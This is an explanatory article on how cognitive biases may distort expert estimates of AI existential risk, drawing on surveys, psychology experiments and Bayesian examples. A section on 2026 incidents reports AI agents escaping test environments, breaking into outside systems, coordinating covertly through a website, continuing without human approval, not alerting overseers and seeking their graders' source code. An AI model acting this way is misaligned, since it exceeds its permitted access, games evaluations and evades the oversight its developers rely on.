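# Cognitive biases in expert estimates of AI risk and their effect on safety funding

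## Expert estimates of AI risk and how a bias in them can be detected

Expert estimates of AI risk are the probabilities that people with relevant knowledge assign to artificial intelligence causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Governments, companies and donors can draw on these estimates when they decide how much to spend on AI safety, the work of keeping AI systems from doing serious harm. No such catastrophe has happened, so experts cannot calculate its probability from past cases and have to use their judgment. Psychologists have shown in many experiments that judgments of probability contain systematic errors, which they call biases to distinguish them from random error and reasonable disagreement. A bias can make a risk look too large or too small.

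The "experts" in this literature fall into three groups. AI researchers publish on machine learning, and most of them do not study catastrophes. AI-risk specialists study the dangers of advanced AI. Superforecasters have a record of accurate forecasts about events a few months or years ahead, and may have no special knowledge of AI. The first two groups overlap, since some specialists also publish on machine learning.

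### The headline estimates

The largest set of estimates comes from AI researchers. AI Impacts, a research group, ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, repeating most of the questions. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) surveyed 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI venues, and Grace and colleagues reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In one version of the question about extinction risk, respondents estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, with no deadline. Kestin and Soares (2026) reused that question in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* and report the AI researchers' answers to it.

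AI Impacts asked its questions again in December 2024 but published the answers only in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), it sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies (about one in ten) and analysed 1,580 of them. AI Impacts warns that researchers at the companies building the most advanced systems are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues from which it took its addresses.

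Figures for the other two groups come from smaller exercises. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, had superforecasters and "domain experts" (its label for participants with specialist knowledge) estimate the same risks. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from the AI-safety and existential-risk communities answered a survey before a summit meeting. The headline results were these:

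| Group | Asked in | Outcome and deadline | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (1,321 answers) | October 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment through AI, no deadline | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers (from 1,580 analysed) | December 2024 | The same | 10% | 18.3% |
| Tournament's domain experts | 2022 | Extinction through AI by 2100 | 3% | – |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction through AI by 2100 | 0.38% | – |
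| AI-risk specialists (59 answers) | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, no cause named | 25% | 34% |

The medians range from 0.38% to 25%, a factor of about 66, but much of that gap may come from differences in the questions. Extinction alone is a narrower outcome than extinction or disempowerment. A deadline of 2100 excludes later catastrophes, and the specialists' question allowed for pandemics and nuclear war. Only the two tournament figures come from the same question asked in the same year, and the domain experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters'. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports the tournament's result as near 3%, which is only the domain experts' figure.

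Answers also vary widely within each group. The commentator Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the AI researchers in the December 2024 survey answered 1% or less, and a quarter answered 25% or more, some as high as 100%. The very high answers pull the mean well above the median, so people who quote "18%" and "10%" may be describing the same set of replies. The Czech site SMARTmania gives both figures for one set of replies in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

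Individual estimates are even harder to compare. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he saw a greater than 10% chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade. The Los Angeles Times quoted him correctly in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), but the summary at the top of the article shortened the period to "this decade". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two more estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the chance of extinction at about 50% and named no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown intervenes. The estimates listed in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) range from under 0.01%, by the machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer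 scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Some people on such lists use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include permanent disempowerment.

Expert estimates of AI risk can differ widely even when the experts are given the same definition. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about a precisely defined risk, extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. The Swedish news service Omni reported in *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* that three mathematics professors answered 60–80%, some respondents called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and others declined to estimate because too little is known.

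Some widely reported figures concern outcomes far less severe than extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged late in 2025 that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030. The paper defined catastrophic as at least a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses.

Alarm among AI-risk specialists has grown since most of these answers were given. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes them moving quickly from serious worry to acute fear about the next few years. According to the magazine, the most influential new evidence is a November 2026 report by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, which concluded that development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. Anthropic redacted the most important data.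 The magazine also calls the specialists a small world, which matters because averaging their estimates cancels random errors but keeps any error that comes from a mistaken argument they share.

### Heuristics, base rates and Bayes' rule

A heuristic is a quick method of thought that usually gives a good approximate answer. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of asking whether R occurs more often as the first or the third letter of English words. It occurs more often as the third, but most people guess the first because words that begin with R are easier to recall. Judging frequency by ease of recall is a heuristic, and the systematic error it produces is a bias.

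A base rate is how often an event has happened in a set of comparable past cases. If 3 of 100 launches of similar rockets have failed, the base rate of failure is 3%. Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 10% to each of 200 events, about 20 of them will happen. Measuring calibration requires many forecasts.

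Bayes' rule states how far a piece of evidence should move an estimate. It is simplest with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Suppose an AI researcher starts with a 5% estimate for existential catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 19. An AI system then breaks out of a test environment, which the researcher thinks is three times as likely if the world is heading for catastrophe as if it is not. Multiplying the starting odds by 3 gives new odds of 3 to 19, which is a probability of 3 in 22, or about 14%. Someone who ignored the starting odds and took the 3 to 1 ratio as the answer would arrive at 75%. Psychologists call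 this error base-rate neglect, but Roy-Stang and Davies (2025) point out in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* that later reviews found people give base rates too little weight more often than they ignore them entirely.

Now suppose the researcher reads a second article about the same breakout, with no new facts in it. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the estimate should stay at 14%. If it rises, the cause is something other than evidence.

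Bayes' rule does not determine the likelihood ratio. One AI researcher may think the breakout is three times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it is not, while another may think it equally likely either way. Both can apply the rule correctly and still reach very different estimates. Changes in survey medians also don't show that anyone applied the rule. The rise in the median from 5% to 10% among AI researchers corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.1, but the two surveys polled different samples, and some of the change may reflect who replied.

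### Looking for bias without an outcome

Roy-Stang and Davies define a cognitive bias as a reliable distortion "compared to some aspect of objective reality". Estimates about the letter R are easy to compare with reality, since anyone can count the letters in an English text. Forecasts of AI catastrophe can't be checked this way. If the catastrophe happens, nobody may be left to score them. If it hasn't happened by 2100, that will be only weak evidence about which forecasts were better. The superforecasters put the probability of survival at 99.62% and the domain experts put it at 97%, so by Bayes' rule survival would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03, even though the two groups' estimates of the risk differ eightfold.

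Researchers can still look for faults in the estimates. Equivalent questions should get the same answer, and answers to logically related questions should be consistent. To test this, researchers usually divide respondents at random and give each group a different version of the question. If the groups are large enough, random errors average out, and any remaining gap between the groups' answers comes from the difference between the versions.

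Yudkowsky describes two groups of professional analysts at the Second International Congress on Forecasting. One group rated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other rated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension, and gave significantly higher figures. This was a mistake, because an invasion and a suspension together cannot be more probable than a suspension alone. The mistake could be detected before 1983 was over and did not depend on what happened that year. The comparison does not show which group was more accurate, and both groups' estimates could have been too high.

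The surveys of AI researchers contain gaps that can be checked in the same way. In the December 2024 round, the median date was 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation. Differences in definition may explain part of the gap. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes the framing of the catastrophe question. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader replies to critics in general that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method.

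Another way to detect bias is to check whether irrelevant information, which has a likelihood ratio of 1, changes an estimate when it shouldn't. Yudkowsky describes an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski, based on a real lawsuit, about a city that had hired nobody to watch a drawbridge. Some participants knew only what the city had known at the time, and 76% of them concluded that a flood was too unlikely to call for precautions. Others also learned that a flood had followed, and 57% of them concluded that the city should have foreseen it and had been negligent. The flood is some evidence about drawbridges, but the city could not have known of it when it made its decision, so it was irrelevant to whether the city had been negligent. A third group was explicitly told to disregard hindsight, and 56% of them still found negligence.

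Irrelevant information is hard to find when testing estimates of AI risk for bias. A reported failure is nearly always some evidence about how AI systems behave, so a higher estimate after such a report is not proof of bias. An experimenter has to keep the facts the same and change something else, for instance by telling one group the facts twice.

Finally, researchers can score forecasts on related questions that resolve soon. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a standing panel to collect numerical forecasts about AI from experts, superforecasters and the public, and measures their accuracy over time, according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr published in Greek. The 2022 tournament included short-run questions for the same purpose. Such scoring does reveal errors. For example, Kestin and Soares note that AI systems became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad,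 a contest for secondary-school students, more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted in 2021.

Forecasters who underestimate the pace of AI progress may also underestimate the danger, if danger grows with capability. They may equally be right that capable systems will stay under control, which is a separate question that a mathematics contest does not test. The checks on consistency and irrelevant information can also miss large errors. A person who answers 0.01% to every version of the question, regardless of irrelevant details, passes both checks, and so does a person who always answers 90%, although at least one of them is badly wrong.

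### From general psychology to AI risk

In a 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, reviewed more than a dozen known biases that might distort judgments of extinction risk. He opened with an imaginary expert who is asked for confident upper and lower limits on a quantity in his own field, using a procedure that the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had applied to nuclear plants. Yudkowsky argues that this procedure, though it looks reasonable, leaves even a leading authority extremely prone to error. Because the example is a thought experiment, it illustrates how elicitation (asking for and recording a probability) could introduce error but doesn't measure how much.

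He expected people to underestimate the probability of extinction for two reasons. Humanity has never experienced an extinction, so no example comes to mind. Most people also underestimate the chance that at least one of several events will happen. If seven independent events each have a probability of 10%, the chance of at least one is 52%. This error applies to extinction in the coming century because any one of several causes would be enough. People also overestimate the chance that every step in a series will succeed. If seven independent steps each have a 90% probability of success, the chance that all succeed is only 48%. An expert who judges AI risk by following one detailed story through all its steps could therefore overestimate the risk.

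In 2018 the AI researcher Andrew Critch drafted a similar overview for a research agenda on AI and human survival. Many famous psychological findings had by then failed to replicate, and Critch chose effects that had held up well. Most of his list concerns how developers judge their own systems. They may overrate their control over a system, persist with a failing design because they have already invested in it, come to like a system through long exposure, or believe that misfortune happens to other people. Each of these biases would lead them to underestimate the risk. Critch thought another bias, insensitivity to the scale of a harm, could push estimates in either direction. A prospective co-author asked him to remove the passage, fearing that AI researchers would not know the field it came from, and Critch published it only some years later.

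Roy-Stang and Davies extended Yudkowsky's list of biases in 2025 and added remedies. They started from existing catalogues, picked the biases that seemed relevant to AI, and dropped those with less convincing evidence. They predict that repeated headlines about doom could lead people to overestimate the danger of AI, while repeated assurances from companies could lead them to underestimate it.

None of these three works reports an experiment on how AI researchers, AI-risk specialists or superforecasters judge AI. They argue that effects psychologists measured in other people, often students, on other subjects should also appear in these groups' judgments of AI. Roy-Stang and Davies propose experiments that could test this. In one, participants would recall their first and most recent encounters with the subject of advanced AI, along with some in between, and rate each as negative or positive.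 If the first and last encounters predicted participants' present views better than the middle ones did, the order of the encounters would be shaping those views.

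## How memorable failures change probability estimates

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually gives a reasonable answer, because people experience or hear about common events more often than rare ones, and so remember more examples of them. It gives a wrong answer when an event is easy to recall for some other reason, such as being recent or shocking.

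### The classic experiments

Tversky and Kahneman (*Availability*, 1973) tested the heuristic in ten studies with about 1,500 participants, mostly students. They first tested whether people can sense how easily they will recall examples. Participants had seven seconds to estimate how many members of a category, such as flowers or Russian novelists, they could name in two minutes. Across 16 categories, the average estimates correlated at 0.93 with the numbers people produced (1 would be a perfect match). People can therefore judge from a quick impression of ease, without first retrieving any examples.

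Yudkowsky's example of the letter R comes from one of these studies, in which 152 people judged five such letters. Of these people, 105 wrongly judged the first position more common for most of the letters, and the median estimate was that it was twice as common. Paying people for accuracy made no difference.

Another study varied how memorable the examples were. Participants heard a list of 19 very famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Those asked to write down the names recalled an average of 12.3 of the very famous ones and 8.4 of the less famous ones. Another 99 participants were asked whether the list contained more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names, even though they had just heard every name.

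Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, looked for the same error in judgments of real dangers. They chose 41 causes of death with known frequencies in the United States and presented them in pairs. For each pair, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, picked the more likely cause of death. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members picked stroke.

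In a separate experiment, 74 people estimated the yearly number of deaths from each cause. One group started from a figure of 50,000 motor-vehicle deaths. On average, this group estimated 688 deaths from tornadoes, which killed about 90 people a year, and 2,138 from diabetes, which killed about 39,000. These averages are geometric means, which limit the effect of extreme answers.

Availability explains only part of these errors. Participants generally overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones, whether or not the deaths were dramatic. To look for the effect of availability, the researchers compared causes of similar frequency and found that estimates were relatively high for floods and tornadoes and relatively low for asthma and diabetes. If existential catastrophe from AI is very improbable, people may overestimate it simply because it is rare, even without a memorable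 incident.

Warning people about the error did not help. In one version of the experiment, the researchers explained how memorable or widely publicised deaths distort judgment and asked participants to resist the effect. These participants did no better than a group that received no warning. In another version, participants saw earlier wrong answers and tried to improve them. Those who had read the explanation moved closer to the truth in 53.8% of cases, compared with 52.4% for those who had not.

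The best-known conclusion from the 1978 data, that people overestimate dramatic causes of death and underestimate quiet ones, has not replicated well. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) reanalysed the data together with two later studies, of 45 people in Germany and 85 in Switzerland, and found the pattern only in the 1978 data. Combined, the three studies favoured "no difference" by about seven to one. The number of deaths from each cause that people could recall among their own relatives, friends and acquaintances predicted their judgments in all three, but the amount of media coverage did not predict them across the three studies.

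Pachur concludes that people use remembered examples but discount those from sources they consider a poor guide. He compared only the rank order of the causes, averaged over participants, so he may have missed smaller distortions. If he is right, an AI failure should affect the estimates of people who investigated it, or who work at the company where it happened, more than those of people who only read about it.

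### Separating recall from emotion

A memorable failure is often also frightening, and fear alone might raise an estimate. Efendić (2021), in *How do People Judge Risk?*, tried to separate the effect of fear from that of memory in an experiment with 143 Americans recruited online. Each participant judged 11 causes of death. For each cause, a computer chose at random whether to ask the participant to recall two or eight people they knew who had died from it, and whether to show a disturbing picture, such as a car crash. Participants then estimated how many people died from that cause each year in the United States and said how much public money should go towards saving one person from dying that way.

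Asking people to recall eight deaths instead of two raised the median estimate from 25,000 to 30,000 and the median sum of money by a quarter. The pictures had no detectable effect on either answer. This suggests that recall affects estimates more than emotion does, but the experiment was a weak test of emotion because the pictures changed people's feelings by only about one point on a 100-point scale. The effect of recall was also small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation.

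In 62.5% of the judgments, participants could not think of anyone who had died from the cause they were asked about. The request for eight names may therefore have worked partly as a hint that such deaths are common. However, when Efendić analysed only those judgments, the request had no significant effect, which counts against that explanation.

When people have to find more examples, the added difficulty can offset the effect of the larger number. Efendić describes an earlier experiment in which people who had to list twelve examples of their own assertiveness rated themselves as less assertive than people who had to list six. Participants apparently took the difficulty of finding twelve as a sign that they were not very assertive. An AI researcher who struggles to complete a long list of AI failures might likewise arrive at a lower estimate of the risk.

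In this experiment, asking for eight deaths raised the estimates but did not make them less accurate on average.

### Dangers without a precedent

An existential catastrophe leaves nothing to recall, which is one of Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting people to underestimate its probability. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge how likely such events are by trying to construct a story that leads from the present to the event. The event seems probable if a convincing story comes to mind, and impossible or very unlikely if none does. This part of their paper is informed speculation and does not report an experiment.

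In a field study by the geographer Robert Kates, people who managed land on flood plains seemed to treat the worst flood they had recently experienced as the largest loss worth worrying about. A recent AI failure could raise estimates of existential catastrophe by making loss of control easier to imagine. But, as with the floods, it could also lead people to picture every future failure as about the same size.

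Tversky and Kahneman also described a clinician who wonders whether a depressed patient will attempt suicide. The clinician remembers depressed patients who did so more easily than the larger number who did not, but a sound estimate needs both groups. Similarly, AI researchers remember the test in which an AI system escaped more easily than the tests in which nothing happened.

### One cause and five reports

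Recalling a failure and learning from it can both raise an estimate, and Bayes' rule helps to distinguish the two effects. In an example with invented numbers, an AI researcher again starts at 5%, and a company reports that some of its AI systems escaped its control. If the researcher gives this report a likelihood ratio of 4, the estimate should rise to about 17%.

Four more reports follow, and all five turn out to describe consequences of the same faulty test set-up. Anyone who knows about the fault from the first report would expect the other four whether or not AI is heading for catastrophe. Their likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the estimate should stay at 17%. If the researcher instead treats each report as independent evidence and multiplies the odds by 4 every time, the estimate climbs quickly:

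| Reports read | Correct estimate if all share one cause | Estimate if wrongly treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 17% | 46% |
| 3 | 17% | 77% |
| 4 | 17% | 93% |
| 5 | 17% | 98% |

Real reports usually fall in between, because a later report adds some new facts. If each of the last four reports had a ratio of 1.2, the final estimate would be about 30%. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake. If the five failures had unrelated causes, the estimate should be 98%, but a researcher who dismissed the last four as "the same story again" would stop at 17%.

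Repeated reports of an event make it easier to recall, even when they contain nothing new, and this can lead people to overestimate how common such events are. Tversky and Kahneman review earlier laboratory studies in which people judged an item to be more frequent when its repetitions were spread out than when they came close together. News of one failure that arrives in pieces over several weeks might therefore make failures seem more common than a single full report would.

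### The agent incidents of 2026

News of this kind came out in the summer of 2026 about AI agents, which are systems that can work on a task for a long time without human supervision. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI brought in outside researchers, whose findings appeared in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, more than 1,000 agents had escaped their isolated test environments over several months. One agent led the break-in and about 700 others followed. Agents also compromised part of OpenAI's own systems.

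More incidents became public over the next two months, and some of them were older than the break-in:

| Company | Incident | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Agents under test attacked outside companies | From April | Late July |
| OpenAI | Agents under test reached the open internet | By 26 May | 26 August |
| OpenAI, according to outside researchers | Agents used a German website to communicate with each other | From May | Early September |
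| OpenAI, according to outside researchers | Attack on a popular software service | May | 11 September |
| OpenAI | Break-in at Hugging Face | July | 21 July |

Metz and Stone give the date of 26 May in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, and NPR describes the German website. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports the attack on the software service and the dates on which the two companies admitted their incidents. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) traces the Anthropic incidents to April. In September, Anthropic disclosed another case in which a version of its Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an outside system.

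Four of the five incidents in the table began in April or May and one took place in July, so the table shows no rise over the summer. But news of incidents came out in July, August and September, so people who followed it might have concluded that failures were becoming more frequent.

It doesn't show a fall either. Some incidents took more than three months to come out, so failures from August and September could have remained unknown until the end of the year. Outsiders were also looking harder after July, when researchers began searching for traces of other escapes and more than 15 American states opened investigations. Such a search can uncover more incidents even if no more are occurring. Calculating a rate also requires knowing how many agents were running each month.

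The five rows also represent fewer than five separate failures. OpenAI staff noticed in late May that agents had reached the internet. The company admitted in August that early signs like this could have led it to respond sooner, so the May escape and the July break-in belong to one failure of oversight. The Anthropic attacks had a different cause, since Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular had accidentally connected the test systems to the internet. The rows therefore represent two to four separate failures. Failures at the two companies are not fully independent evidence either, because both companies build similar systems under similar commercial pressure.

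People who judge by the public record could also underestimate the number of failures. Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, a firm that works on securing advanced AI systems, told NPR that outsiders depend on developers to look for such incidents and report them honestly. In his view, developers did neither in recent cases. California requires companies to report "critical" incidents, but the OpenAI incidents fell below the legal threshold.

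### What experts said afterwards

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's three investigators, wrote that the Hugging Face break-in "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was comparing it with incidents from about six months earlier. The 50% describes how closely the incident resembled a takeover, but readers could easily mistake it for the probability of one. Because Cotra had studied the agents' behaviour directly, she was one of the best-informed commentators, but the incident would also come to mind very easily for her.

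Evan Hubinger published his estimate of more than 10% in the same week of September as several of the disclosures. A single estimate made after the incidents doesn't show how much they changed his view. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that week over the danger of AI, told NPR that his concern came from seeing how fast AI systems were improving. He mentioned the Hugging Face break-in for a different reason, saying it had made it easier to reach agreements between American AI companies to slow down.

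Critics say AI-safety campaigners overstate the danger, according to Hindustan Times. Some sceptics also suspect that OpenAI and Anthropic had financial reasons for wanting to delay their stock-market listings.

Measuring how much the incidents changed expert estimates would require asking the same people the same question before and after July 2026. The surveys behind the headline estimates can't measure this, because respondents answered all of them before July. AI Impacts published the rise in the AI researchers' median while the incidents were in the news, but the incidents couldn't have caused it, because the researchers had answered more than a year before any of them happened.

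Even comparing answers from before and after July would not isolate the effect of the incidents, because Anthropic and OpenAI both published statements in June about AI systems that could help build their own successors. An AI-risk specialist who gave a higher estimate in September than in May might have been responding to those statements.

### How strong the evidence was

The incidents were arguably strong evidence. AI-safety researchers had long discussed the possibility of losing control of AI systems, but most thought they had years to solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times. The agents escaped and worked together without human direction. Some wrote that people had not approved what they were doing and continued anyway. NPR reports that at most six agents considered alerting a person, and none did. Some gave up their remaining computing resources to gather information for the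 others.

Someone who kept a low estimate before 2026 partly because nothing like this had ever happened now has good reason to raise it. The increase may correct an underestimate caused by the lack of examples.

The circumstances of the test weaken the evidence. Metz and Stone report that OpenAI had given the agents broad hacking tasks and switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. A break-in under those conditions is fairly likely whether or not AI is heading for catastrophe, so the break-in alone has a likelihood ratio not far above 1. The agents' aims also appeared narrower than a takeover. Most of the agents involved were trying to get the source code of the software that would grade them, although the investigators found that motives varied and were sometimes unclear.

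How the agents treated each other may be more informative. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now heads the AI Futures Project, said he had expected them to be more selfish and more willing to report one another. Their secret cooperation should raise an estimate of the risk of losing control only if such cooperation is more likely among AI systems that will eventually escape human control than among systems that will not, and his surprise alone does not establish that.

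Outsiders have limited information for judging this. OpenAI brought in investigators but gave them only part of its data, and they called their own review brief. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another of the three investigators, jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI systems to analyse what had happened. Kokotajlo and other researchers consider the attack on OpenAI's own systems much more worrying than the one on Hugging Face. OpenAI has released few details of that attack and did not let outsiders investigate it.

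## How vivid stories and news coverage change perceived risk

Few people saw the AI failures of 2026 firsthand, and nobody has seen an existential catastrophe, so nearly everyone learns about these dangers from other people's accounts. Some accounts are vivid (concrete, emotional and easy to picture), some reach people repeatedly through the news, and some describe a whole scenario in detail, with a date, a company and a sequence of events. These properties often occur together, but they affect judgment in different ways. A short report about one victim can be vivid with hardly any detail, and a dull claim can become familiar through repetition.

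### One victim or many

Ward, Noetel and colleagues tested the effect of vividness in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*. They wrote two versions of short stories about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. One version of each story was about a single victim, and the other used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. The 1,794 participants, members of the public in the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

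Concern rose after all the stories, and it rose 0.06 points more on the concern scale after those about a single victim (p = 0.016). In a sample of this size, that p-value corresponds to roughly a tenth of a standard deviation, a very small effect.

The researchers then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another variable. Participants' ratings of how vivid the story was accounted for 0.04 of the 0.06 points, and the remaining 0.02 could easily be chance. Whether the risk seemed controllable made almost no difference. A figure caption in the same post describes the single-victim stories as less vivid, but the coefficients match the text. The analysis can't prove that vividness caused the extra concern, because the researchers assigned the stories at random but not the vividness ratings. Participants may have rated a story as vivid because it frightened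 them.

The study also measured concern rather than perceived probability. Someone who becomes more concerned about chemical weapons may think an attack is more likely, or may only care more about it.

Earlier research on single victims gives further reason for caution. The identifiable-victim effect is the tendency to do more for one identified person than for many people described in numbers. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, point out that a classic experiment on this effect compared two appeals for money that differed in several ways. The appeal about a single victim had a picture, told a story, concerned a child and explained how the money would help, while the other was a list of statements about whole populations. Any of these differences could have produced the result. Hart and colleagues ran two experiments to deal with such problems, with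 924 and 1,085 participants, and found no significant difference between one victim and many. Some other large replications have also failed. Ward and Noetel's stories are less open to the objection about mismatched appeals, because the team edited the versions to match in length and tone.

A story about one victim can reduce support for public action. In earlier studies that Hart and colleagues review, Americans who read about one poor person supported welfare less than those who read national statistics on poverty. People who read a news story about many threatened polar bears supported climate policy more than those who read a story about one bear.

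Photographs, sound and concrete words can also make a message vivid. Taylor and Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1982 and concluded that the effect of vividness was "weak if existent at all". Blondé and Girandola (2016) quote that conclusion in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, but reach a somewhat more favourable one from 43 experiments with 7,575 participants in total. Vivid messages changed attitudes by an average of 0.31 standard deviations and intentions by 0.39, but these figures fell to 0.17 and 0.22 when the researchers excluded the most extreme results.

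The results varied greatly between experiments, and in some the vivid message was the less persuasive one. The effect on attitudes was also weaker for negative topics, such as disease, than for positive ones, and AI catastrophe is a negative topic. Most of the experiments tested health messages or advertisements on students. Blondé and Girandola consider it unlikely that unpublished null results inflated their averages, but their test for this was close to significant (p = 0.07 and 0.09), so the true effects may be smaller than those averages.

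Kisielius and Sternthal (1986) suggest in *Examining the Vividness Controversy* that the results are mixed because vivid material brings more related thoughts to mind, and judgment shifts in whichever direction those thoughts support. A vivid story about an AI takeover might therefore raise the estimate of an AI-risk specialist who thinks of supporting arguments, and lower the estimate of an AI researcher who thinks of technical objections.

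Extinction may also be hard to make vivid. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that harms close to people's own lives raised concern more than extinction did. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to connect extinction with themselves. The researchers work for advocacy and policy groups and want to mobilise the public.

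The effect of one vivid message is therefore too small to explain much of the gap between estimates of 0.38% and 25%. Years of such messages might have a larger effect, but these experiments did not test that.

### Do warnings of catastrophe crowd out other concerns?

Some critics say that stories of AI catastrophe make people worry about the wrong problem. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks today. If this criticism is right, reading about extinction should make people less worried about harms such as discrimination and misinformation.

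Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this prediction in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening texts in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they differed in content but not in style. One group read five items presenting AI as a threat to humanity's existence. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, another group read five about present dangers, such as discrimination or misinformation. A third group read about benefits of AI, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated various harms and benefits.

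The table shows how the ratings of people who had read the catastrophe headlines differed from the control group's. An asterisk marks differences that remained statistically significant after correcting for the large number of hypotheses.

| Rating | Scale | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
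| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the 0.42-point drop in May fits the criticism. It narrowly missed significance after the correction (adjusted p = 0.051) and did not reappear in June's larger sample. In February, the catastrophe headlines raised concern about immediate harms. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

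The experiments show that five headlines can make AI seem more dangerous to the public. The clearest result comes from a question about AI's "capability" of causing existential harm, which Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect mixed likelihood with severity. They added a separate question about likelihood over the next ten years, but the article gives no figure for how much the catastrophe headlines changed the rated likelihood of catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi also measured the effect right after a single exposure.

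A survey of 403 Americans in October 2025 also suggests that worry about one AI risk does not displace worry about others. *Study Report*, by Travis M., covered 16 concerns, from low-quality AI content to superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at almost everything). People who were more worried about any one of them tended to be more worried about every other, with an average correlation of 0.48. Part of that correlation may arise only because some people choose high or low numbers on every question.

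Institutions could still neglect present harms even if individuals do not, because government offices have limited staff and newspapers have limited front-page space. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about the Zurich experiments, which it treats as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not against distraction in how institutions set agendas or distribute money.

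### What the news covers

Catastrophe did not dominate news about AI up to late 2024. If it had, repetition could have made it seem more probable than less publicised harms. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o to list the harms and dangers each article described, which produced 47,731 entries from 16,312 articles. Societal risks received the most coverage, followed by risks to legal rights. Existential risks came fifth of six categories, ahead of only environmental risks.

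In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same researchers used a different set of categories to compare six countries. The table gives the percentage of each country's articles on AI harms that mentioned each category. An article could mention several.

| Country | Economy, society and environment | Deliberate misuse | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
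| South Africa | 44.6 | 32.5 | 24.2 | 18.9 |
| United States | 37.3 | 31.1 | 20.2 | 19.5 |
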